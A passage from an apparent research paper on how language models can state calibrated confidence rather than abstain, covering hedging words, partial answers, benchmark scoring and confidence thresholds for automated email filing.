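A model that abstains applies one threshold for every user. If it instead answers "A, with about a 70 per cent chance of being right", a reader for whom errors do little harm can use the answer, and another can look it up. The same response then works for users with different values of L, as long as the stated probability is informative.

Unprompted hedging has been a poor guide to whether an answer is right. Tomani and colleagues counted words such as "perhaps" and "maybe" in Llama 2's answers. The counts barely separated right answers from wrong ones, with an average AUROC of 0.53, against 0.69 for semantic entropy in the versions trained on human feedback. They were more useful for questions that have no answer, identifying about half of them. Llama 2 is an old model, and a count of hedging words is a much cruder signal than a stated percentage. Some newer models'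 percentages are informative, as the *ConfidenceBench* results showed, but others do worse than someone who guesses and says so.

Percentages can also sound absurd, as in Kalai and colleagues' example of a model that is "1/365 certain" of a birthday. They mention other ways to express uncertainty, such as leaving out details or asking a question. Suppose a model is 90 per cent sure that someone was born in the autumn but has no idea of the date. At L = 3, it shouldn't name a date, but it can say "in the autumn" because its confidence is above the 75 per cent threshold. A benchmark that has categories only for right answers, wrong answers and abstentions has no natural score for this response, although it may be the most helpful one.

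Hedging also creates a problem for the posterior definition. Because the examples in the prompt contain only bare labels, adding "perhaps" to a correct label could make it count as a hallucination. As a remedy similar to the one for abstention, the system can return its answer and its confidence separately. An evaluator can then check whether the answer is in the likely set and whether the confidence matches how often such answers are right.

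Reporting confidence separately from the answer also helps software that acts on answers automatically. A program that files emails can apply Chow's rule to a probability of 0.7, but it needs an explicit instruction for handling "perhaps". If nobody has tested whether the model's stated probabilities are reliable, it is safer to calibrate a threshold on similar emails and send any new email that scores below it to a person.
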